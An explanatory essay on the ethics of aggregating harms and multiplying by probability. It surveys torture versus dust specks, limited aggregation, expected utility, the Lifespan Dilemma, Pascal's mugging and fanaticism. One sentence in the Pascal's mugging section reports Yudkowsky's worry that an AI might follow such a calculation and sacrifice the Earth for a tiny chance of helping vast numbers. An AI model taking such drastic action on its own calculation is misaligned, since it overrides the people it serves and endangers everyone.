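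Elif was at least consistent, but most people who choose the specks would presumably not go this far. They could instead ignore very small chances of torture and rank it above specks only when it is reasonably likely. This gives up strict priority, and it is hard to defend when people take the same small risk many times, because the combined chance of torture can become large.

### A line that nobody can find

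Yudkowsky also found it incredible that moving an atom the smallest possible distance could turn an ordinary harm into an infinitely worse one. Defenders of lexical priority can reply that the line between the two kinds of harm is vague, like the line between people who are tall and people who aren't. Some people are tall and others aren't, even though nobody can name the millimetre at which a person stops being tall.

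*Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas, 2021) uses a chain of comparisons to show how vagueness can hide a false step. In this example, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and contains more pleasure in total. The chain starts with a few hours of ecstasy, and each step doubles the length and makes the pleasure slightly less intense. Each new pleasure seems to outdo the last. But the chain ends with a very long pleasure that a person barely notices, which can't outdo the first because it isn't ecstatic. At least one step must therefore be false, though nobody can say which, because "ecstatic" has no exact boundary.

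A simple model shows why every step can still look right. Suppose there are a hundred equally good places to draw the line, each between two neighbouring levels. A step across any one of those places is correct on 99 of the hundred ways of drawing the line, so it is nearly true. But the whole chain crosses the line wherever it is drawn. People can safely rely on one or two such steps, but not on all of them.

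Rachels and Derek Parfit had objected that this is the wrong comparison, because each millimetre in the puzzle about tall people seems to make no difference, whereas each step in a chain of pains is supposed to make things worse. Thomas answered that his own chain also has steps that seem to make a real difference, yet still fails because of vagueness. He left open whether the same is true of pleasures and pains in general.

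Bentham's Bulldog replies that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad, and doubts that badness can be vague at all. This is close to a bare assertion, and many moral matters do look vague, such as how late a person can be before they owe an apology. But even if the line is vague, fifty years of torture falls on one side of it and a speck on the other. Any chance of torture, however tiny, would still decide every choice in which specks were the only other concern. Appealing to vagueness therefore addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about the atom, but not his complaint that the lesser harm would never matter.

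Other philosophers say some neighbouring harms in the chain are incomparable, meaning neither is worse but they aren't equally bad. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* gives the example of someone who prefers neither coffee nor tea and still can't choose when the coffee comes with a dollar. If two pains can be like this, giving the milder one to more people might not make things worse.

But a dollar is a small addition, and most people would take the coffee if it came with $100,000. The chain fails only if, at some step, no increase in the number of victims ever settles the comparison. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call this radical incommensurability and consider it a significant drawback. They make the same objection to appeals to vagueness, because the question of which outcome is worse would have to stay unsettled however many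 people were added. Incomparability also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint if torture is still worse than any number of specks. Someone could avoid the complaint by saying that torture and specks are incomparable, but then they couldn't say that the specks are better.

### Going round in circles

Temkin and Rachels concluded from such chains that "worse than" isn't transitive. On Temkin's account, the factors that matter in a comparison depend on which two outcomes are being compared. When two pains are almost equally intense, the number of victims determines which outcome is worse, but when one pain is torture and the other a speck, the difference in kind does. So if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, we have no reason to expect A to be worse than C.

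Warren Quinn gives a good example of such preferences, which Wu retells with round numbers. A machine gives someone electric shocks at a level from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (excruciating). Each press of a button raises the level by one and pays the person $10,000. Each level feels practically the same as the last, so pressing always seems worthwhile. After a thousand presses the person has $10 million but is in agony, and would gladly give the money back to return to zero. These preferences are circular, even though none of them is obviously silly.

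The usual objection is that a trader could exploit such a person by charging for every swap around the circle. Bentham's Bulldog gives another objection that doesn't involve a trader. Suppose that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and that none of them affects the value of the others. Having A and B should be better than having B and C, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But both pairs contain B, and C is better than A, so having B and C should also be better than having A and B, which is a contradiction.

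Bentham's Bulldog, following Theron Pummer, notes that giving up transitivity still leaves the line that made lexical priority hard to believe. For each level of pain, we can ask whether any number of people suffering it could be worse than one person's torture. For pain just short of torture the answer is surely yes, and people who prefer the specks say no for specks. The answer has to change somewhere between the two, at a step so small that nobody would feel it. This argument compares each pain directly with the torture, so it doesn't rely on transitivity. Someone who accepts intransitivity to avoid a sharp line will still need to say that the line is vague.

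*Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, a 2025 article about priority setting, defends a theory under which one group can have priority over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. It argues that "ought to have priority under these conditions" is a more complicated relation than "better than" and needn't be transitive. This distinction allows "better than" to remain transitive, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose among all three groups.

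### A ceiling on the specks

Others accept transitivity but cap the total, as one reader did in 2007 by ranking the victims. Bentham's Bulldog considers a version in which each speck counts half as much as the one before, so even infinitely many are only twice as bad as one. Someone who thinks the thousandth duck on a pond matters less than the tenth may find this reasonable. It also avoids the sudden jump that lexical priority requires.

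Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection to the halving rule as the reader who joked about a sealed box of sufferers in the next galaxy. Under this rule, the 101st victim counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth as much as the first. A defender can answer that the speck is just as unpleasant for that person but adds less to the world's total. This distinction makes sense, but it means that a person can't tell how important it is to prevent a harm without knowing how many strangers have already suffered it.

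Limiting the total harm counted for each decision would avoid that, but the total would then depend on how people divided up their decisions. One act that put specks in a trillion eyes would count as less than twice as bad as a single speck, while a trillion separate acts with the same result would count as a trillion times as bad.

The same rule creates a worse problem if it applies to serious pain. In the scalding water example, each step lowers the temperature by a hundredth of a degree and multiplies the victims by 100. Scalding 100 people is almost twice as bad as scalding one, which brings the total harm very close to its ceiling. The ceiling is slightly lower for water a hundredth of a degree cooler, so scalding 10,000 people in the cooler water is slightly less bad than scalding 100 in the hotter water. Scalding a million in still cooler water is less bad again.

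A slower decline than halving could raise the ceiling, but the same thing would happen with enough victims. Applying the ceiling only to mild pains would require a line between mild and serious ones, which the ceiling was supposed to avoid. A limit on the badness of specks, applied consistently, leads to conclusions that are harder to believe than the one about torture.

### Comparing people one at a time

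Scanlon thought Jones should be rescued because a rescuer should be able to justify the decision to each person affected, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. This reasoning has little to do with how harms sum. Elif made a similar point by calling a trillion specks a trillion isolated events.

Taken strictly, this would also mean saving one person from death rather than any number of people from paralysis. Few philosophers accept that, and many therefore allow some adding up of harms. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* notes that even Scanlon thought his argument for saving the larger of two groups, when everyone faces the same harm, could extend to weaker but still relevant claims. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that reasoning person by person, done properly, leads to adding in some cases and not in others.

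This view is called limited aggregation. Frances Kamm developed an early version, and *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A rescuer adds up the claims on each side, but leaves out any that are too weak to be relevant to the strongest claim they compete with. Saving enough people from being bedridden for life can then outweigh saving one person from death, but preventing very minor harms cannot, however many there are. Philosophers disagree about what makes a claim relevant. Kamm thinks it would be disrespectful to a dying person to weigh someone's finger against their life. Voorhoeve has suggested asking whether someone could permissibly save their own finger and let another person die. Presumably they couldn't, so the claim to keep a finger would not be relevant.

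Limited aggregation explains most people's judgements better than any other view here, but its verdicts form a cycle. To use Joe Horton's numbers, suppose that a rescuer should save 20 arms instead of one life, and 400 fingers instead of 20 arms, but one life instead of 400 fingers. If all three options are available, every choice has a problem, because the rescuer would have chosen differently if one of the rejected options had been missing. The rescuer would have saved the arms instead of the life without the fingers as an option, the fingers instead of the arms without the life, and the life instead of the fingers without the arms.

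Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, argued that every form of limited aggregation also faces a dilemma when groups grow or merge. He was extending Patrick Tomlin's argument in *On Limited Aggregation* about people joining or leaving the groups. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, sets the problem in a hospital that can send its staff to only one ward. Ward A holds a dying man, and Ward B holds a thousand people who will each lose a finger. The staff should go to Ward A. Then a hundred people about to lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five in Ward B.

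Ward A now has an even stronger case, yet under some versions of limited aggregation the staff should go to Ward B. The five limbs outweigh the death, and once the death is outweighed, the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs. Hart agrees with Horton that this is absurd and rejects every version that leads to it. But no version can avoid the other problem. Here are four choices between pairs of groups, with the group that should win each one on Hart's assumptions.

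| First group | Second group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The limbs |
| 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers |
| 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | The dying person |
| 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs | The people facing paraplegia |

Suppose the hospital puts the dying person in one ward with the people facing paraplegia, and the people whose limbs are at risk in a second ward with those whose fingers are at risk. Going by the first two rows, the second ward should win, because both of its groups won separately, but going by the last two rows, the first ward should win for the same reason. Bentham's Bulldog raised the same problem for people who deny transitivity, using A, B and C instead of patients.

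Hart thinks limited aggregationists can accept that two choices may each be right separately but wrong when combined, just as a football team whose players are each better than their counterparts can still lose to a team that plays well together. In the merged wards, he proposes comparing each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The claims of people who would lose a limb are then outweighed by the claims of those facing paraplegia, and no remaining claim is strong enough to outweigh the death. The hospital can tell the people who lose a limb that it was saving others from paraplegia, which is a better explanation than most others it could give.

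Horton objected that the right decision could depend on the length of someone's arms. A rescuer who could reach only one pair of buttons at a time should save the limbs and then the fingers, but one with slightly longer arms, who could press two buttons together, should save the other groups. Hart replies that timing doesn't matter, and that choices should be evaluated together only if one restricts the other, as it would if two buttons shared a wire. That seems right, and it answers the objection about arm length, but it still means that hospital administrators can change which patients ought to get treatment by moving their beds.

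### Driving for aspirin

The best case for adding up small harms starts from things nearly everyone already does, rather than from dust specks. Suppose that driving to a pharmacy to buy medicine for a headache has a one in 100 million chance of killing a pedestrian. Almost nobody thinks the driver should stay at home, but 100 million of these trips will kill one person on average. If each trip is acceptable, it is hard to see why curing 100 million headaches would not be worth one death.

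In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar writes that always choosing to save one life over preventing any number of headaches fits common sense when people know exactly what will happen, but that in the real world they never do. If limited aggregation applies only when outcomes are certain, it offers little guidance in ordinary life.

A defender might say that pedestrians accept the risk because they go to the pharmacy too. Horton's 2020 argument, which Wu retells, blocks this reply with a case in which the people put at risk get nothing in return. You walk down a corridor with a zillion rooms on each side. Each room on the left holds a person with a headache, and each room on the right holds someone else. At each pair of rooms, you can press a button that cures the headache but gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. At the end a ticket is drawn, and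 whoever holds it dies.

Pressing any one button to cure a headache seems fine, because it is no riskier than driving to the pharmacy. Someone who presses every button cures a zillion headaches and kills one person for certain. But if they faced that as a single choice at the start, a limited aggregationist would tell them not to kill the person to cure the headaches.

*Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) describes a similar problem that Parfit had found, which doesn't involve risk. It arises for the claim that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose a million people face this choice a million times, with a different person in line for the year each time. If the year is chosen every time, everybody gains one year. If the minutes are chosen every time, everybody gains 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years. Refusing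 to add up the minutes therefore leaves everybody worse off.

Wu's own example does the same thing to limited aggregation with only three choices.

| Day | Saved | Not saved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

Each choice follows from Horton's numbers. By Wednesday night the rescuer has saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. They could have saved twice as many of each by making the opposite choice each day.

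Wu nevertheless defends limited aggregation. He distinguishes two ways to make a series of choices. Someone can consider only what the current choice will affect, or plan the whole series and follow the plan. Wu says Horton's argument depends on both approaches being right, and that they conflict in other cases too. In Quinn's example, each press of the button makes sense as a single choice, but a plan to keep pressing it does not. A limited aggregationist who adopts only one approach avoids the contradiction.

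Wu's other examples are less convincing. In one, morality requires a person to suffer an extra second of great pain whenever this would spare a hundred others an hour of it, but it can't require decades of suffering. Wu says that 20,000 such seconds add up to about five and a half decades, but the correct total is five and a half hours. Reaching five and a half decades would take more than 1.7 billion choices, each sparing a hundred people, and it is much less obvious that someone may refuse to help that many.

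Wu admits that both approaches also have drawbacks. A rescuer who considers only the present choice saves half as many people over the week as they could have. A rescuer who plans ahead saves the two lives on Monday, although they would have saved the 40 arms if Monday's choice had been the only one. Horton imagines that this rescuer has a weak heart and may not live until Tuesday. Whether they should save the lives or the arms on Monday then depends on their health, even though nothing about the people in danger has changed.

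These arguments don't show that 3^^^3 specks are worse than torture, since that choice comes up only once and involves no risk. They are much more persuasive when applied to governments, insurers and hospitals, which make the same kind of choice thousands of times. An official who sets speed limits and ignores benefits because each is small will probably leave nearly everyone worse off over the years. The official could avoid this by planning all the choices together, but would then be doing something very close to adding.

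### What each position must accept

| Position | What its defenders reject | What they must accept |
|---|---|---|
| All harms add up | The judgement that torture is worse than any number of specks | With enough viewers, Jones should stay in the transmitter room |
| Lexical priority | At least one step in the chain | The tiniest chance of the worst harm matters more than any amount of lesser harm |
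| A vague line, or incomparable harms | The certainty that every step makes things worse | The same conclusion about tiny chances, and comparisons that no increase in numbers can settle |
| "Worse than" isn't transitive | Chaining the steps together | Circular preferences, and still a line somewhere |
| A ceiling | Nearly every step, each by a little | Scalding 10,000 people can be better than scalding 100 in water a hundredth of a degree hotter |
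| Limited aggregation | Chaining verdicts about whom to help | Options that nobody takes can change whom to help, and a series of right choices can leave everyone worse off |

Limited aggregation looks like the best alternative to adding everything up. Its defenders can agree that the specks are worse in total and still deny that anyone may leave a person to be tortured to prevent them. The ceiling seems the weakest alternative, because it fails even when all the harms are of the same kind. The others mainly restrict adding across harms of very different sizes, so they are weaker objections to an argument that weighs deaths against deaths, as most of the case for preventing extinction does.

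## Multiplying by probability, from ordinary gambles to tiny chances

Few choices about saving lives come with a guarantee, so even someone who counts every death equally has to decide how much a chance of preventing one is worth. The fourth premise is that outcomes count in proportion to their probability, so a 10% chance of saving 500 people is worth a tenth as much as saving them for certain. Yudkowsky's choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500 is a mild test of this premise. He says most people take the 400.

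### One choice, two descriptions

In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky then describes the same options in terms of deaths. Either 100 people die for certain, or there is a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 500 people do. He reports that a majority prefer the gamble when it is described this way.

He cites no study for either majority, but the pattern resembles the results of an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save the 200. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people were certain to die under the first, and 78% of this group chose the gamble.

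Both of Tversky and Kahneman's programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is wrong, but it is a mistake to let the wording decide. Yudkowsky changed the numbers so that the gamble saves more people on average, and he concluded that people who refuse it are being foolish. The fact that people switch when the wording changes doesn't show this on its own, because someone who takes the certain option under both descriptions is consistent. People who gamble aren't necessarily multiplying either. Yudkowsky imagines one of them saying that even a 75% chance of saving everyone would be worth it, but that gamble would save 375 people on average, 25 fewer than the certain option.

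### Consistent choices

Another inconsistency, which the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, doesn't depend on wording. Yudkowsky wrote two posts about it a few days before "Circular Altruism". He and Allais used examples about money, but the same inconsistency can arise with lives. Suppose someone prefers saving 400 people for certain to a 90% chance of saving 500. If both options become ten times less likely to work, the choice is between a 10% chance of saving 400 and a 9% chance of saving 500. Many people would presumably switch to the 500, since 9% and 10% feel about the same.

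If *u*(*n*) is the value this person puts on saving *n* people, and saving nobody has a value of zero, the first choice implies that

*u*(400) > 0.9 × *u*(500),

and the second that

0.1 × *u*(400) < 0.09 × *u*(500).

Multiplying the second line by ten gives the opposite of the first, so no values for 400 and 500 lives can justify both choices. Yudkowsky also showed how to profit from someone who makes both choices. Suppose a draw gives the rescue a 10% chance of going ahead. Before the draw, the person pays a penny to switch to the plan that might save 500. If the rescue goes ahead, they face the original choice and pay another penny to switch back.

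In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people who avoid this kind of trouble. It requires four things of a person's preferences:

- They can compare any two gambles.
- Their preferences are transitive.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If A is better than B, then a 10% chance of A is better than a 10% chance of B, and the same goes for any other probability and whatever happens the rest of the time.

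Someone who switches in Allais's problem breaks the last condition. Anyone who satisfies all four conditions chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, called its utility, and always took the option with the highest average utility.

The theorem doesn't specify how fast utility rises with the number of lives saved. If it rises with the square root, the certain option scores √400 = 20 and the gamble scores 0.9 × √500, or about 20.1, so the gamble narrowly wins. If it rises with the cube root, the certain option wins by about 7.4 to 7.1. A person who values lives by their cube root can therefore refuse the gamble and still satisfy every condition of the theorem. Ruling this person out requires Yudkowsky's assumption that lives don't diminish in value, which isn't part of the theorem.

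The assumption is fairly safe for ordinary gambles, because a few hundred lives are a small part of the world's population. Someone who refused the gamble because each additional life is worth less would have to restart the count for each decision, like the donor who scored every good deed separately.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defends maximizing expected utility, agrees that the theory doesn't determine what people should value. In *On expected utility, part 2*, he imagines someone deciding whether to take a walk or stay home to guard a garden from deer. If the garden is worth ten walks, they should go out only if the chance of deer is below 10%. The theory doesn't supply the garden's worth or the chance of deer, and only requires the person to use numbers that fit with their other choices.

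### Once or a thousand times

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* explains that a common reason for multiplying by probability is that it works in the long run. Suppose a rescue service chooses a thousand times between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500. If it always takes the certain option, it will save 400,000 people. If it always gambles, it will save about 450,000, give or take 5,000, with almost no chance of saving fewer than 400,000.

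Someone who faces the choice only once will save either 500 people or nobody, not the expected 450. The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, and briefly, so they make too few decisions for their luck to even out. The objection matters most when the chance of success is tiny, since a one-in-a-million gamble takes about a million tries, on average, to succeed.

Wilkinson replies that in moral matters people should consider everyone's decisions together, because many people's choices determine how the world goes. He admits that this isn't decisive. It is a good reply for hospitals and charities, whose successes and failures are largely separate, but it doesn't help with a gamble that could destroy the world, because nobody would be left to take later gambles.

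### Room for caution

Lara Buchak has developed a theory for people who count every life equally but are still wary of risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call it the best-defended alternative to the standard account of risk. It uses a separate function *r* to adjust the probabilities, so that a chance *p* of saving *n* people, and otherwise nobody, is worth

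*r*(*p*) × *u*(*n*).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *p*², which gives the 90% chance a weight of 0.81. The gamble is then worth 405 lives, slightly more than the certain 400. With *p*³ it is worth about 365, so the certain 400 is better.

The theory can also allow the Allais pattern. Someone might give a certainty full weight but multiply any lower probability by three quarters. The 90% chance of saving 500 is then worth 337.5 lives, which is less than the certain 400. In the second choice, a 9% chance of saving 500 is worth 33.75 lives, which is more than the 30 for a 10% chance of saving 400. Such a person can say they care about how badly things might go as well as the average outcome, which is not unreasonable. But they will still pay the two pennies unless they make a plan before the draw and stick to it.

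Carlsmith argues against this caution with a harder choice, between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people on average, but it saves nobody 99 times out of 100. He gives three reasons for taking it.

First, a small chance can be built from a series of larger ones. Many people would choose a 50% chance of saving two lives over saving one for certain, a 50% chance of saving four over saving two for certain, and so on. After seven steps, they have just under a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people, which is clearly worse than a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Even someone who wants 2.6 times as many lives at each step should accept Carlsmith's gamble.

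His second reason uses an urn with 100 numbered balls, where all 1,000 people survive if ball 1 is drawn. Bob, one of the 1,000, has no reason to care whether his rescue depends on ball 1 or ball 2. The same is true of everyone else, so we can rearrange them until ten people survive whichever ball is drawn, which is surely better than saving one. But a cautious person can reply that moving Bob to ball 2 is already an improvement, because somebody now survives if ball 2 is drawn. The rearranged lottery is then better than the original, so it could be better than saving one person even if the original isn't.

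The third reason is the most persuasive. If the rescuer would choose at random which one of the 1,000 drowning people to save, each of them has a 0.1% chance of living under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so every one of them would want the rescuer to gamble. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's example. If nobody knows which 100 of the 500 people in danger would die under the certain option, each has an 80% chance of living under that option and a 90% chance under the gamble. It is hard to justify to all 500 an option that every one of them thinks is worse.

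Outside a thought experiment, people usually have less reason to trust the 1% figure than the claim that they can save one person. One of Carlsmith's readers noticed that his reluctance to take the gamble came partly from imagining an emergency, where he couldn't be sure the chance was really 1%. When he imagined a slower case with known odds, the gamble looked much better.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

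Carlsmith notes that the coin flips can continue past seven. If there is always some larger number of lives worth another flip, a person should eventually give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vast. He calls this a red flag, and it is one reason he is interested in theories that cap utility.

In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Sam Bankman-Fried publicly accepted a version of this. He then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the biggest donors to effective altruism. Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths wouldn't interact, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could be sure of the odds. Setting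 those points aside, he said he would play. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that he might instead end up with an enormously valuable existence.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if something is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | about 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | about 1 in 2 × 10^29 | about 10^30 | 7.24 |

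The average rises by 2% each round, so someone who maximizes it never has a reason to stop. But after ten rounds there is almost certainly nothing left. The argument from the long run doesn't help, because nobody can make up a loss in the next round. The result also depends heavily on whether value rises in proportion to the number of people. If it rises with the square root, a 51% chance of two Earths is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, of the present one, and nobody should play even once.

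Carlsmith's third argument also weighs against this bet. Everyone alive today would face a 49% chance of death and gain nothing from a second Earth they would never see. The bet looks good only to someone who also counts the people on the new Earth, who won't exist unless the bet succeeds.

FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. His answer to Cowen shows that people who control billions of dollars can take such thought experiments seriously. It doesn't show that expected-value reasoning caused the fraud, and Yudkowsky's rule about means would have forbidden that fraud.

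### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky had posed a similar problem in 2009, in *The Lifespan Dilemma*. You begin with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For one penny, Omega, a godlike being from LessWrong's thought experiments, offers to extend the long life to 10^(10^(10^10)) years while lowering your chance of getting it from 80% to 79.99992%. The original number of years has ten billion digits, and the number of digits in the new one is itself ten billion digits long.

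Omega keeps offering the same trade for free. Each trade multiplies your chance of survival by 0.999999 and adds another ten to the tower of powers. After *n* trades your chance is 0.8 × 0.999999^*n*. No single trade looks alarming, because it takes almost 700,000 of them to bring your chance down to 40%. But after about 2.3 billion trades it is 1 in 10^1000. If you win, you will live for a number of years written as a tower of 2,302,360,800 tens. You will almost certainly be dead within the hour, and Omega now offers to sell you back your original gamble for another penny.

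Valuing each extra year less than the last isn't enough to avoid the trades. Even for someone who values a life by the logarithm of its length, which is already pessimistic, the first trade raises the value from 10^10 to 10^(10^10). They need a ceiling on how good a life can be, or a reason to refuse a particular trade.

The dilemma grew out of Wei Dai's argument that anyone who puts no limit on the value of a longer life must prefer some absurdly small chance of a long enough life to an 80% chance of a shorter one. Yudkowsky broke the exchange into small steps, so that anyone who rejects the ending has to reject a step. He had used the same method against people who chose the dust specks. He wrote that the Repugnant Conclusion and the choice between torture and specks both had obvious answers, but that this dilemma "actually confuses me".

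One commenter suggested that he had seen how stupid scope insensitivity was and jumped to the opposite extreme, in which life never loses value however much of it there is, and that the right answer might be somewhere in between. Another advised him to refuse some step arbitrarily, because human motives don't fit together into a single theory. Refusing would keep him alive, but he had not accepted arbitrary refusal as an answer from people who chose the specks.

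### Pascal's mugging

The probabilities in the Lifespan Dilemma are at least known. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. This number has one more arrow than the number of dust specks, which makes it vastly larger.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. But to ignore him on grounds of expected value, you need the chance that he is telling the truth to be no more than about 1 in 3^^^^3. A standard way of making Occam's razor precise halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit it takes to write down, so one needing 20 bits starts at about one in a million. This penalty is too small to offset 3^^^^3, because numbers can grow much faster than the length of their descriptions, and a short program can define 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky imagined a decimal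 point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and then a 1. If you multiply 3^^^^3 by that fraction, the result is still practically 3^^^^3.

The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal life makes it worth believing in God. Yudkowsky thought this was easy to answer, because for every possible god who rewards belief there is another who punishes it, and the infinite rewards cancel out. Some commenters similarly argued that the mugger might kill the people because you paid. But people tell the truth somewhat more often than chance, and with this many lives at stake the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying. Another commenter objected that if he paid, anyone could control him by naming a large enough number. This is a sensible reason to adopt a policy of refusing, but the harm of being robbed for a lifetime is also negligible compared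 with 3^^^^3 deaths.

Yudkowsky wouldn't hand over the five dollars either, and wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'." He worried that an AI might follow the calculation without a human's sense that something had gone wrong, and sacrifice the Earth for a tiny chance of helping 3^^^^3 people. He had discussed the problem with colleagues since 2006 without finding a satisfactory solution, and he asked philosophers reading the blog for help. Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* turned the problem into a dialogue in which Pascal gives the mugger his wallet.

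Yudkowsky later regretted the name "Pascal's mugging" because people began to use it for any charity with very high stakes, even when the chance of success wasn't small. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a more recent dialogue set in a pub, the stranger needs no magic, only the tiny chance that an everyday action such as buying him a pint could affect the future of humanity.

### Reckless or timid

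Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty extends beyond expected value. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

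Any theory that ranks such tickets must be reckless, be timid, or deny that "better than" is transitive, and all three options are unattractive. A reckless theory holds that for any certain good and any probability, however small, there is a prize large enough to make the gamble better. Other philosophers call this fanaticism. A timid theory holds that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. If a theory is not timid, a larger prize can always make up for a slight drop, so a long enough series of good trades leads from a certain good to a gamble with as small a chance as you like. If "better than" is also transitive, that gamble is better than the certain good, which makes the theory reckless.

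Putting a ceiling on value makes a theory timid. Suppose ten billion years of happy life comes extremely close to the ceiling, and you must choose between two coin flips. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add almost no value, so the extra second of misery can outweigh them. On such a theory, you should then choose the first flip, giving up the chance of a vastly longer life to avoid the chance of one more second of misery.

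As with a ceiling on specks, helping people here would count for less if things had gone wonderfully in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a Utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A ceiling is meant to stop people from chasing unlikely possibilities, but under one it can be better to help a few people only if the conspiracy was real than to help everyone alive if it wasn't.

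Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But people can divide outcomes as finely as they like. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so all of them would be ignored. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the possible outcomes, except to break ties. But if the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is still no better than a chance just above it of creating one. A chance of 1.1 in 100,000 also still counts, and with a large enough prize it can outweigh any certain good.

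Buchak's theory doesn't help much either. Her function *r* shrinks a small probability, but a large enough prize makes up for this unless the result is zero. Someone who uses *p*² would treat a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion and still pay a mugger who promised enough.

Recklessness has problems too, as the St Petersburg gamble shows. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble better than every prize it could give, so whatever you won, you would rather hand it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory leads to something like this, unless it gives up the even more obvious principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They find both timidity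 and recklessness implausible for many kinds of goods.

### A defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of eventually allowing infinitely many happy lives. He concludes that funding it is the better choice even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, and that the same is true if the number of lives is finite but large enough.

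He knows that this sounds absurd, but he distrusts people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Yudkowsky used the bird survey in much the same way, and both arguments have similar limits. The experiments are a good reason to take a 1% risk more seriously than people do, but they don't show that a chance of 1 in 10^100 should decide anything.

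Wilkinson's main argument is about what follows from rejecting fanaticism. Suppose someone won't give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a tiny chance of saving a vast number. They care about the total value of everything that ever happens, including in the ancient Indus Valley civilization, and they are extremely uncertain how well life went there. If this uncertainty is wide enough, saving one more life barely changes the chance that the world's total reaches any particular level. A long shot with a large enough prize improves that chance by at least as much for every level, so it now has to be the better option, even though it doesn't affect what happened in the Indus Valley.

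But suppose archaeologists discover exactly how well life went there. Whatever they find, the uncertainty is gone, and the person goes back to refusing the long shot. The person knows in advance that the research would change their mind, but can't change it without the research. Wilkinson considers this far more absurd than fanaticism.

The example requires very strange uncertainty. By his calculation, a 1 in 10^100 chance would be better than saving one life only if the person's uncertainty about the Indus Valley spread over something like 10^100 lives. Wilkinson would answer that the Indus Valley shouldn't matter even then. Russell (2021) examines this argument together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*.

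Fanatics also have a version of the same problem. Suppose a fanatic is offered two separate St Petersburg tickets, A and B, which are equally good. Whatever A turns out to pay, the fanatic would rather have B. The fanatic therefore knows that learning A's result will make them prefer B, but can't prefer B now, because the same reasoning would also make them prefer A.

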